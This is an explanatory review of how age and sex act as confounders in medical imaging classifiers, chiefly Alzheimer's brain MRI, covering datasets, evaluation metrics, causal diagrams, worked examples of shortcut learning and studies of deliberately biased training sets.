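# Age and sex as confounders in medical imaging classifiers: how shortcuts arise and whether disentangling methods remove them

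## Background: diagnostic classifiers, metadata and confounding

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical scan and outputs a probability for each of several diagnoses. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn their own cues from thousands of scans labeled with a diagnosis. Some of those cues have nothing to do with disease. For example, a brain scan also contains information about a person's age and sex. If the patients in the training data are older than the healthy people, or more often men, a network can score well partly by detecting age or sex. It may then miss the disease in a young patient, or perform poorly at a hospital where patients and healthy people are similar in age.

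### From scan to diagnosis

The standard example in brain imaging is classifying Alzheimer's disease. The input is usually a T1-weighted MRI scan, a three-dimensional grid of brightness values in which grey matter, white matter and fluid look different. The output is one of three groups: normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (measurable trouble with memory or thinking that falls short of dementia), or Alzheimer's disease. Many studies drop the middle group. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines the task as a function from a scan X to a label Y, which is either "cognitively normal" or "Alzheimer's disease".

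*Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. Software first corrects gradual variations in brightness across the image, removes the skull, aligns the brain with a standard template and rescales the intensities. It then resamples every scan to 128 × 128 × 128 points, or about 2.1 million numbers.

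The first part of the network, the encoder, reduces a scan to a short list of numbers called the representation. The network in *Multi-modal Imputation for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) does this in five blocks. Each block slides small three-dimensional filters over the volume and keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which makes the grid coarser. The number of filters grows from 32 to 256 across the blocks, and a final averaging step produces the representation. When Brima and colleagues combine scans with clinical data, their image encoder produces a representation of 128 numbers. The last part of the network, the much smaller prediction head, turns the representation into one score per diagnosis and rescales the scores so that they add up to one.

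In symbols, the encoder f maps a scan x to a representation z = f(x), and the head h maps z to a prediction h(z). Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, adjusts f and h together to make the average error over the N training scans as small as possible:

minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ( h(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

The error ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. Nothing in this sum distinguishes shrinkage of the hippocampus, a memory region that Alzheimer's disease damages early, from any other pattern that correlates with the label.

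### The datasets

This research repeatedly uses a handful of public datasets. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara and colleagues, 2026) gives the age ranges for the first three.

- ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, is a long-running study at many North American sites that enrols people from normal cognition through to Alzheimer's disease, aged 55 to 95.
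- OASIS-3, from Washington University in St. Louis, follows a mostly healthy community group aged 42 to 97, some of whom have developed dementia.
- HCP, the Human Connectome Project, holds scans of about 1,100 healthy young adults aged 23 to 36, and so has no patients at all.
- UK Biobank is a health study of about half a million British volunteers, aged 40 to 69 when they joined, and has scanned the brains of many of them.
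- CheXpert is a Stanford collection of chest X-rays whose labels a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained on 100,014 of its images, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis and sex as the confounder.

ADNI and OASIS-3 have similar average ages, at 74.7 and 72.4 years, but they differ in other ways that matter for a classifier. Men make up 55% of ADNI and 44% of OASIS-3. In the scans that Brima and colleagues selected, Alzheimer's disease accounts for 19% of ADNI and 5% of OASIS-3.

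### How to read the scores

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of patients whom the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class, so in a two-class task it is the mean of the share of patients and the share of healthy people whom the classifier gets right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Chance level for both balanced accuracy and AUROC is 50% in a two-class task. Recall, precision and balanced accuracy depend on the cut-off, the score at which the classifier starts to call someone ill, whereas AUROC covers every possible cut-off.

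Accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. On the 1,323 normal and 85 Alzheimer's scans from OASIS-3, a program that called every scan normal would have an accuracy of 94% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Precision changes with the share of ill people in the test group, even when the classifier stays the same. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value* (2023) plots this for a test that catches 99% of patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. Its precision is 91% if half of those tested are ill, but 34% if one in twenty is.

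From the brain scan alone, Brima and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.94 on ADNI for telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, 0.75 for mild impairment against normal cognition, and 0.60 for Alzheimer's disease against mild impairment. When they trained on ADNI and tested on OASIS-3, the figures were 0.88, 0.67 and 0.57. In both tests, the classifiers did worse on the two comparisons involving mild impairment, which are the clinically interesting ones.

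Reported results also depend on how researchers split the data. If slices or repeat scans of one person land in both the training set and the test set, a network can succeed by recognising the person. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) used the older OASIS-1 collection, kept each person on one side of the split, and reported an accuracy of 72% and an AUROC of 0.78.

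### Confounders, shortcuts and a causal diagram

Metadata are the facts a dataset records about a scan or patient apart from the image, such as age, sex, hospital and scanner. Some of them are confounders. In epidemiology, a confounder is strictly a common cause of two things that makes them look related. Machine-learning authors use the word more loosely, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, recommends keeping it for the causal sense. Medical imaging needs a definition between the two, because age can distort a study without having caused anyone's illness. In this wider sense, a confounder is a variable linked to both the image and the diagnosis that creates or distorts the association between them.

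A shortcut is a cue that a trained model uses and that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Confounding is a property of the data and does not guarantee a shortcut, since a model trained on a badly confounded dataset can in principle ignore the confounder.

The relations between age, disease, diagnosis and scan are easiest to follow as a diagram in which each arrow means "causes". An arrow runs from disease to scan because Alzheimer's disease visibly shrinks brain tissue. Another runs from disease to diagnosis, the label in the patient's record. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, separate disease from diagnosis because nobody observes the disease directly and the label can be wrong. Age has an arrow to scan, since healthy brains also change over the years, and an arrow to disease, since dementia becomes far more common after 65.

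The scan and the diagnosis are now connected both through the disease and through age. Age affects how the scan looks, and it also affects the disease and therefore its label. A network can use the connection through age to predict the diagnosis without any information about what Alzheimer's disease does to the brain. Sex can take the place of age in this diagram. Either can also change how a disease looks. Jones and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because of tissue density.

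Recruitment can also create a link between age and disease. We can represent this by adding a variable to the diagram for whether a person was selected for the dataset, with arrows into it from age and from disease. A training set contains only people who were selected. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that two factors that both influence selection can become correlated among the people selected, even if they are unrelated in the population.

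A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a disease affects one in ten people at every age, so age doesn't predict it, in a town with equal numbers of young and old residents. A study recruits 90 old and 30 young patients from a hospital ward, and 30 old and 90 young healthy volunteers through a university notice board. A rule that calls every old person ill and every young person healthy would have a balanced accuracy of 75% in the study, but only 50%, the level of chance, in the town.

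That fall is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data on which people later use the model. Castro and colleagues sort such shifts by what has changed. The people may differ in age or sex, the disease may be rarer or more common, or the scanner may be different. Several changes often occur together. In one of their examples, researchers train a model on scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, and a hospital then applies it to a younger population with an ordinary 1.5-tesla scanner. A shortcut doesn't lower measured performance as long as the test data share the training data's link between confounder and diagnosis, so a test set drawn from the same study usually won't reveal it.

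### Three reasons why age can predict a diagnosis

If the patients in a dataset are older than the healthy people, age may be a real risk factor, the difference may be an accident of who was available, or age may be a proxy for the hospital or scanner. These cases look the same in a table of ages and diagnoses, but they need to be handled differently.

Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Jones and colleagues argue that this link will persist when a hospital uses the model, so forcing the network to ignore age would discard clinically meaningful information. They would even consider giving the model the patient's age as an extra input. The Darmstadt survey complicates this argument a little, because it treats a correlation as spurious or relevant only in relation to a task. Age is relevant to estimating how likely a person is to have Alzheimer's disease, but it is still a shortcut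 if the task is to find the damage the disease has done. This matters in practice because a neurologist already knows the patient's age, so a classifier whose predictions partly reflect age gives her less new information than its score suggests.

*Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) gives the clearest example of an age difference that happened to arise from recruitment. The study's 122 patients with HIV had an average age of 51, while its 223 healthy controls had an average age of 45 and varied much more in age. This gap is no reason for a classifier to treat youth as evidence against HIV infection. However, HIV may itself speed up brain ageing, so some changes that look like effects of age could be signs of the disease.

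Recruitment can also hide an association that exists in the population. Age is the strongest known risk factor for dementia, yet Brima and colleagues report broadly similar age distributions across the three diagnostic groups in ADNI. We therefore can't infer from the epidemiology alone how much a network trained on ADNI could gain from using age.

Age can also be correlated with the imaging site or scanner. Suppose a memory clinic supplies most of the patients, and a university department with a newer scanner supplies most of the younger, healthy volunteers. Age, scanner and diagnosis are then correlated. A classifier may still use differences between the scanners' images to predict diagnosis after a correction for age alone.

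Avci and colleagues used a numerical summary of scanner settings, made without access to the images, to predict the volume inside the skull for 500 people in OASIS-3. The summary accounted for 74% of the variation. Scanner settings do not affect head size, and Avci and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that different settings go with different mixes of people across sites.

Jones and colleagues stress that researchers cannot tell from the observed data alone which of these situations holds. They also need to know how the study recruited its participants. Jones and colleagues' rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and ask whether the link would still exist there. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would still exist, but the six-year gap in the HIV study would not, nor would a link that depends on which clinic owned which scanner.

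### Older corrections and networks that learn their own features

Medical researchers had ways of dealing with confounding long before deep learning. They could match patients with healthy people of the same age and sex, or use regression to subtract the effect of age from each measurement. Both methods suited studies that used a program to compute a fixed set of measurements from every scan, such as the volumes of particular brain regions, and then fitted a simple statistical model to them.

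Matching and regression are harder to apply to deep networks. Zhao and colleagues point out that matching discards scans, which deep networks need in large numbers, and that regression requires features that exist before training starts. An encoder learns its features from the raw image, and they keep changing until training ends. Researchers therefore looked for corrections that could act on the representation as it forms. CF-Net, which Zhao and colleagues propose, does this by training the encoder against a second network that is trained to predict the confounder from the representation.

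## How age and sex show up in a brain scan

A network can use age or sex as a shortcut only if it can recover them from the image, and it can do this very well with brain MRI. Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2025), in *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis*, trained networks on scans of 34,918 UK Biobank participants and tested them on scans from an imaging centre that had supplied no training data. Their best network told men from women with an AUROC of 1.00 and estimated age with an average error of 2.66 years. On three smaller datasets from other studies, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 and the average age error was 5.0 to 5.8 years.

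### Ageing and Alzheimer's disease change the same regions

The brain loses tissue with age, and its fluid-filled cavities, the ventricles, expand into the space. In *Intracranial volume*, Brzezinski-Rittner, Moqadam and colleagues (2026) compared UK Biobank participants aged 44 to 82. Older participants had a thinner cortex, the brain's outer layer of grey matter, with less surface area in every region.

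Alzheimer's disease causes many of the same brain changes as ageing. Hwang, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Alzheimer’s disease neurodegeneration from typical brain ageing using machine learning*, found that the lower part of the lateral ventricles grows with both age and the disease, while the middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, shrinks with both. Their results suggest that the hippocampus also shrinks in ordinary ageing.

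They measured the overlap using two scores computed from the volumes of 145 brain regions. The data came from 4,054 people in ADNI, OASIS and two other studies pooled by the iSTAGING consortium. SPARE-BA is the age that a regression model predicts from the volumes. Subtracting the person's real age gives the brain-age gap, which is positive if the brain looks older than it is. SPARE-AD comes from a classifier trained to separate patients from healthy people, and measures how far a brain lies on the patients' side of the boundary.

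In the first version of the scores, the brain-age gap and SPARE-AD had a correlation of 0.51, which suggests that ageing and Alzheimer's disease affect some of the same tissue. The brain-age gap alone separated patients from healthy people with 73.8% accuracy, although it was not trained to detect disease.

SPARE-AD rose with age among healthy people, with a correlation of 0.33, even though Hwang and colleagues trained the models on 718 patients and 718 healthy people with similar average ages and sex ratios. Matching the groups on age therefore doesn't guarantee a score that is independent of age. A classifier that gives higher scores for a small hippocampus will tend to score older healthy people higher, whatever the ages in its training set.

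Some of those healthy people may have had early Alzheimer's disease without symptoms, so Hwang and colleagues selected new groups using tests for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. The correlation between the brain-age gap and SPARE-AD fell only to 0.40. They then trained the brain-age model on healthy and affected people together. This made the regions that the disease shrinks less reliable for predicting age, so the model gave more weight to others, such as the cerebellum. The correlation fell to 0.06, and the brain-age gap separated patients from healthy people with an accuracy of only 57.6%, while SPARE-AD's accuracy was still above 80%.

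Ageing and Alzheimer's disease leave patterns different enough for a model to separate, at least when it starts from regional volumes and amyloid tests define the groups. Separating them slightly weakened the correlation between SPARE-AD and a standard test of cognition among people with mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease, from 0.61 to 0.56 (ignoring the sign). Hwang and colleagues think this is because ordinary brain ageing contributes to patients' cognitive problems.

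### Correcting learned features for age

The same overlap makes it hard to interpret the features a network learns. In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied BrainIAC, a general-purpose network for brain MRI that represents each scan as 768 numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts those numbers into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one scan. The aim is for each feature to correspond to one recognisable thing. They labelled each feature by what it correlated with across 13,218 ADNI scans, such as diagnosis, sex, or APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

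Nerrise and colleagues write that without a correction for age, nearly every feature appears related to Alzheimer's disease, because both the feature and the diagnosis correlate with age. They therefore used partial correlations:

ρ = (r_fd − r_fa · r_da) / ( √(1 − r_fa²) · √(1 − r_da²) )

Here r_fd is the correlation between the feature and the diagnosis, r_fa between the feature and age, and r_da between the diagnosis and age. The product in the numerator is the correlation we would expect between the feature and the diagnosis if age were the only thing connecting them. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.30 with diagnosis and 0.50 with age, and diagnosis has a correlation of 0.40 with age. The product is 0.20, and the partial correlation is 0.13, less than half the original correlation.

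Before the correction, every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis, so labelling each one by its strongest correlation put none of them in the Alzheimer's category. After it, five of the 16 most frequently active features were related to Alzheimer's disease, six to sex and five to APOE4. The disease label seems meaningful, because seven features with that label predicted which people with mild impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for age, sex and APOE4 together.

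The effect of the correction depends on r_da, the link between diagnosis and age in the sample. If r_da is zero, the formula subtracts nothing. It may be small in ADNI, where Brima and colleagues found broadly similar ages across the diagnostic groups. Nerrise and colleagues do not report how many features looked disease-related before the correction.

### Sex and head size

The most obvious difference between men's and women's brain scans is size. In the UK Biobank sample that Brzezinski-Rittner and colleagues used, the average volume inside the skull was 1,525 ml for men and 1,337 ml for women, a difference of 14%. In *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI*, Ebel, Domin and colleagues (2023) classified 3,298 adults from north-eastern Germany by this volume alone. Calling everyone above 1,530 ml a man and everyone else a woman was right 82% of the time.

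Researchers disagree about how much of the sex signal is left once they remove head size. Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*, trained 12 kinds of classifier on the grey-matter volumes of 116 regions in young adults from HCP. With uncorrected volumes, average accuracy was above 80%, about the same as with head size alone. Simply dividing each volume by head size was a poor correction, because most regions don't grow in proportion to the head, and it made women's regions look larger than men's. A better method fits a regression line of regional volume on head size, with slope b, and subtracts the part that head size predicts:

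corrected volume = volume − b × (head size − average head size)

After this correction, accuracy fell to about 60%. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues concluded that overall size accounts for most of the sex differences in grey-matter volume.

Ebel and colleagues dispute this. They selected 1,166 men and women with the same distribution of head sizes, so that head size could no longer predict sex, and still reached an accuracy of 92.7%. Accuracy was 92.2% with an unmatched random sample of the same size. The classifier trained on the matched sample was 85% accurate on HCP. The signal was spread widely across the brain, although the cerebellum alone gave an AUROC of 0.95.

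The studies probably disagree partly because their data differed in detail. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues gave their classifiers 116 totals per person, whereas Ebel and colleagues used a map of grey matter at every point in the brain. The correction also matters. Brzezinski-Rittner and colleagues matched 5,647 women with 5,647 men on age and head size, and found small differences, with some regions larger in men and others larger in women. When they applied the regression correction to an unmatched sample, they found almost the same pattern, but the differences were about 63% as large as in the matched sample. Because head size and sex are correlated, correcting for head size also removes some of the sex difference, so the 60% accuracy probably understates the difference that remains.

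In *Representative scale-invariant characteristics of male and female brains in magnetic resonance images*, Toews, Vázquez Romaguera and colleagues (2025) described each brain by small image regions, normalised each region for size, and predicted sex with 91.9% accuracy, which supports the higher figure. We should still be cautious about published accuracies in general. Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning or morphometric scaling?*, reviewed 35 studies of sex classification and found that only a minority of those with high accuracy had explicitly corrected for head size or tested on other scanners. But the matched comparisons are good evidence that a network could still predict a patient's sex if every brain were rescaled to the same size.

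### What else "sex" can stand for

Men and women differ in grip strength as well as head size. In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) originally wanted to predict grip strength from brain scans, using data from 1,045 young adults in HCP. A model that combined several kinds of MRI accounted for 54% of the variation in strength among 75 people held out of training. After they corrected both the brain features and the strength scores for sex, it accounted for 7.5%. The original model apparently relied mostly on differences between men and women.

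They then reversed the analysis and predicted sex. Accuracy ranged from 68.0% to 93.3% depending on the kind of MRI, and the combined model was the most accurate. When they regressed grip strength out of the brain features, the range fell to 57.3% to 69.3%.

Grip strength alone predicted sex with 94.7% accuracy, better than any of the brain models, so removing everything that correlates with strength also removes most of what correlates with sex. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the sex classifiers were detecting strength. When two traits are this closely linked in a dataset, we can't tell from a correction which one the features reflect. Similarly, researchers who correct a diagnostic classifier for recorded sex also remove part of whatever correlates with sex in that dataset. The test group was also small, so each person accounted for 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

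### Anatomy or scanner settings

Networks could recognise age and sex from the scanner as well as from anatomy, if one hospital scans more women or older people than another and its images have a recognisable look. Avci and colleagues tested this by splitting each scan into an anatomy part and a contrast part. Contrast is how bright the different tissues appear, which depends on the scanner and its settings.

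The split uses two existing models. MR-CLIP trains one encoder on images and another on records of scanner settings, so that a scan and its own record get similar lists of 512 numbers and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. The image encoder therefore learns whatever in the scan reveals the settings, and its output is the contrast part. DIST-CLIP adds a network that turns the scan into an anatomy image, which keeps the shapes but suppresses differences in brightness. This network is trained to make the same anatomy look alike under different settings.

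To check the split between anatomy and contrast, Avci and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a known quantity from each part, on 500 people from OASIS-3. The anatomy part explained 95.3% of the variation (R²) in the volume inside the skull, and the contrast part explained 80.5%. Contrast was better for identifying which of 15 groups of scanners and settings a scan came from, with a balanced accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 42.5% for anatomy and 6.7% for chance.

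The split is therefore far from clean. Avci and colleagues argue that little of the head-size information in the contrast part leaked from the image, because scanner settings alone accounted for 74% of the variation in head size. They attribute this to different mixes of people across sites. The mix of men and women can't fully explain it, though, because sex accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the UK Biobank figures above. Even if the settings predicted everyone's sex perfectly, they would account for well under 74% of the variation through sex alone.

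Avci and colleagues then trained networks to predict sex, race and age from each version of the scans. Achara and colleagues had also built sex and race classifiers for brain MRI, but without separating anatomy from contrast. With joint training on OASIS-3, ADNI and HCP, the results were:

| Attribute | Raw scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (balanced accuracy) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
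| Race, Black or white (balanced accuracy) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Age (average error in years) | 3.91 | 4.35 | 5.21 |

Removing most of the contrast information did not affect sex prediction. The contrast part did worse on all three attributes, and differences between the datasets could explain its result for age. HCP participants are on average more than 40 years younger than those in the other two datasets. If ages within each dataset roughly follow a bell curve, a program that identified the dataset and predicted its average age would be wrong by about 5.4 years, almost the same as the contrast model.

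The contrast signal also transferred poorly between datasets. When Avci and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on each of the others, balanced accuracy for sex from contrast was at or near chance in five of the six combinations, between 0.50 and 0.59. The exception was training on ADNI and testing on OASIS-3, which reached 0.70. Balanced accuracy from anatomy ranged from 0.61 to 0.89.

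The contrast models used smaller networks than the image models, which may explain some of their disadvantage. The race results are also uncertain, especially in ADNI, which had only 84 Black participants. Neither problem affects the main result for sex, which compares raw scans and anatomy images using the same kind of network.

Harmonisation adjusts scans so that images from different scanners look alike. The anatomy images are in effect harmonised scans, and sex was just as easy to predict from them. Harmonising can also make a sex classifier work better on a different dataset. When a classifier was trained on ADNI and tested on HCP, its balanced accuracy was 0.62 with raw scans and 0.81 with anatomy images, perhaps because the network could no longer rely on contrast patterns specific to ADNI.

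Harmonisation can stop a diagnostic classifier from using the scanner as a proxy for age or sex, but an older person's enlarged ventricles are still visible. Removing anatomical variation indiscriminately would also remove signs of Alzheimer's disease, which are anatomical too. Avci and colleagues instead recommend identifying the anatomical features that carry demographic information and controlling for those, while keeping the ones that matter for the diagnosis.

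## How an unbalanced training set creates a shortcut

A network is likely to use age or sex to make a diagnosis if either is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. We can check for this correlation by comparing the proportion of patients across age groups and between the sexes. If the proportions differ, detecting age or sex lowers the average error on the training scans, and ordinary training minimizes only that error.

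### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains 500 patients, 80% of them old, and 500 healthy controls, 20% of them old. The scans also show a disease marker, which 75% of patients and 25% of controls have. Among people with the same diagnosis, the marker is equally common in old and young. (Real markers are less tidy, since ageing and Alzheimer's disease shrink some of the same regions.) The numbers of people are then:

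| | Patients | Controls | Chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, marker present | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| Old, marker absent | 100 | 75 | 57% |
| Young, marker present | 75 | 100 | 43% |
| Young, marker absent | 25 | 300 | 8% |

The most accurate classifier labels a person ill if their chance of illness is above 50%. Here it labels every old person ill and every young person healthy, whether or not they have the marker.

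We can get the same result by giving each cue a weight, which is the natural logarithm of how much more common the cue is among patients than among controls. Being old has a weight of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and having the marker has a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Being young and lacking the marker have the same weights with a minus sign. Because the two cues are independent within each diagnosis, and there are as many patients as controls, the weights simply add up:

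log-odds of illness = ±1.39 (age) ± 1.10 (marker)

The log-odds of illness are 0.29 (a 57% chance) for an old person without the marker and −0.29 (43%) for a young person with it. The diagnosis therefore follows age whenever age and the marker conflict.

This classifier correctly classifies 80% of the training set, but it misses all 100 young patients and wrongly flags all 100 old controls. Its accuracy falls to 50% in a new cohort where half the patients and half the controls are old. A classifier that used only the marker would be right 75% of the time in both cohorts.

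The marker still affects the classifier's probabilities, so the AUROC in the new cohort is 0.625, a little better than chance but down from 0.88 in the training data. A hospital could raise the cut-off so that only old people with the marker are classified as ill, but accuracy would still be only 62.5%.

This shortcut can arise even when training works correctly. A classifier that always predicts a probability of 50% has an average log loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.56 with the marker alone, 0.50 with age alone, and 0.42 with both, so the best classifier for these training data uses age as well as the marker.

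The result depends on the proportions. If 70% of patients and 30% of controls were old, age would have a weight of only 0.85. The classifier would follow the marker whenever it conflicted with age, and would be right 75% of the time in both cohorts. Experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also found that networks pick up a shortcut more readily as its correlation with the label grows.

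### When the true signs would be enough

In this example, age provides information that the marker doesn't. But Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a network can use a shortcut such as age even when the scan shows the disease perfectly.

Puli and colleagues simulated cases that each consisted of 300 numbers. One number always equalled the correct label, +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut, which had the same sign as the label in 90% of training cases and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 cases classified all of them correctly. On new cases in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, although the first number still equalled the label.

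Many different sets of weights classify the training cases perfectly. Ordinary training of a linear model tends towards the smallest weights that get every case right by at least a fixed margin. The shortcut's values are large, so a small weight on it is enough for most cases. The model fits the remaining tenth, where the shortcut is wrong, using whatever noise happens to distinguish them, and that noise doesn't help with new cases. On new cases, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

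Puli and colleagues also proved that if there are more training cases than features, a model that gets every case right by exactly the same margin must rely only on the perfect feature. The loss function can therefore contribute to a shortcut, as well as any imbalance in the data.

The shortcut's size in this simulation represents how easily a model can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this property availability and finds that it can matter more than how well a cue predicts the label. In brain MRI, head size is probably easier to extract than slight damage to the hippocampus, because it affects the whole image. Medical datasets are also small, so a network may be able to memorise the few people who don't fit the pattern. It would then have almost no error on the training scans, so the shortcut would be hard to notice.

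### Deliberately biased Alzheimer's data

Achara and colleagues tested whether an Alzheimer's classifier would use sex or race if either predicted the diagnosis. They first checked that two networks, ResNet50 and SwinTransformer, could detect both from a scan. ResNet50 has 50 layers, uses filters like those of the encoder described earlier, and started from weights learned on ordinary photographs. SwinTransformer divides the scan into patches and compares them with each other, and it was trained from scratch.

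The scores below are F1 scores, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. ResNet50's score comes first in each cell.

| Dataset | Women | Men | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.84 |
| HCP | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.93 |

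The scores for White participants are less impressive than they look. The ADNI test set had 132 White and 17 Black participants, so a program that called everyone White would have an F1 score of 0.94 for White participants. The scores for Black participants are more informative but less certain, because each of the 17 that the network misses lowers recall by about six percentage points.

For the main experiment, Achara and colleagues built several versions of ADNI with the same shares of patients and healthy people. In the baseline version, the proportions of men and women were about the same in the training and test sets. In the two sex-biased versions, most of the training scans came from patients of one sex and healthy people of the other, for example ill men and healthy women. Most of the test scans came from the opposite groups, here ill women and healthy men.

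An inverted test set like this is harsh on a classifier that relies on age to tell patients from controls. In the worked example, such a classifier would label only 20% of people correctly if we swapped the age distributions of the two groups.

Performance was clearly worse on the sex-biased versions than on the baseline, and the F1 score fell more for Alzheimer's disease than for normal cognition. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. A shortcut would produce this pattern, as in the worked example, where switching from the marker to age raises accuracy from 75% to 100% for old patients and young controls and lowers it from 75% to 0% for young patients and old controls.

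A shortage of examples could produce a similar pattern. If Alzheimer's disease looks somewhat different in women, a network trained on very few women with the disease might miss it in them, even if it doesn't use sex to make its predictions. Achara and colleagues raise this possibility for SwinTransformer, whose performance fell steeply for Black people with Alzheimer's disease.

The ADNI race data included only 85 Black participants, compared with 658 White ones, so Achara and colleagues couldn't make the training and test sets differ as much by race as they had by sex. They made one race-biased version instead of two, and performance dropped less than in the sex experiment. They say stronger evidence would require more Black participants.

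### Comparing the brain regions that the networks used

Achara and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of a shortcut by asking which parts of the brain each network relied on. They used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. For every test scan, they averaged these contributions within each region of a brain atlas and ranked the regions. They then averaged the ranks over all the scans, and did this for the baseline classifier, the biased classifier and the classifier trained to detect sex. Finally, they calculated two differences for each region:

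B = rank in the biased classifier − rank in the baseline classifier

P = rank in the sex classifier − rank in the baseline classifier

If the biased classifier uses sex, the regions that became more important to it should be the ones that matter for detecting sex, so B and P should be correlated. For the two sex-biased datasets, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 with ResNet50, and 0.66 and 0.67 with SwinTransformer. For the race-biased dataset, they were 0.32 and 0.08.

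These correlations are hard to interpret because B and P both subtract the same baseline ranks. Even if the three sets of ranks were unrelated but equally variable, B and P would have a correlation of about 0.5. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to allow for this. One of the sex-biased datasets gave a significant result with both networks, including the correlation of 0.85, but the other gave a significant result with neither. The race result was significant only for SwinTransformer, where the correlation of 0.08 was too low to suggest that the two classifiers used the same regions. The region analysis is good evidence of a sex shortcut in one dataset, but weak evidence of a shortcut in the other two.

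A follow-up study dealt with some of these problems. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tested the biased and the more balanced classifier on the same people, with equal numbers of men and women for each diagnosis. The training data for the biased brain classifier came from 320 people:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
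| Normal cognition | 174 | 4 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 2 | 140 |

A rule that called every man ill and every woman healthy would classify 98% of these people correctly, and a network could memorise the six exceptions. The biased classifier was less accurate than the balanced one in its worst group, the combination of sex and diagnosis with the lowest accuracy. The regions it used still resembled those used by the sex classifier after correction for the baseline ranks (partial correlation 0.89).

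The same study found larger gaps between the biased and balanced classifiers on chest X-rays. In that experiment, only 50 of the 10,000 training images went against the link between sex and fluid around the lungs. The biased ResNet50 classified only 26% of people in its worst group correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The effect may have been smaller in brain MRI because 2% of the brain scans went against the link, compared with 0.5% of the X-rays. Sex was also harder to detect in the brain scans, where a classifier trained to recognise it was 79.3% accurate, compared with 92.4% on the X-rays.

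### Changing the sex ratio without linking sex to disease

In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) also varied the proportions of men and women in ADNI training data, but found no clear tendency for a classifier to work better for the sex that dominated its training set. This appears to contradict the findings of Achara and colleagues.

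Petersen and colleagues set aside test groups of 100 people, with 25 men and 25 women for each diagnosis. From the remaining people, they drew sets of 379 for training and validation, each with 34.1% patients and either 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They repeated this with different test groups and splits, and trained two kinds of classifier. One was a convolutional network that received the whole scan. The other was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its only inputs were age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

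The sex ratio had no significant effect on the logistic regression, which also outperformed the network on average. The network tended to do better for both men and women when its training set included more women. This trend was statistically significant only when the network predicted whether people's mild impairment would become Alzheimer's disease within five years or remain stable, a harder task that it hadn't been trained for. In that task, accuracy rose for both sexes, and the AUROC rose for men.

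Petersen and colleagues suggest that women may show more severe cognitive decline than men with the same amount of brain damage, and may therefore be diagnosed earlier in the disease. Scans of women might then be more useful for training. Age is another possible explanation. The men who had Alzheimer's disease or would develop it were 75.7 years old on average, and the women 72.0, so changing the sex ratio also changed the patients' ages.

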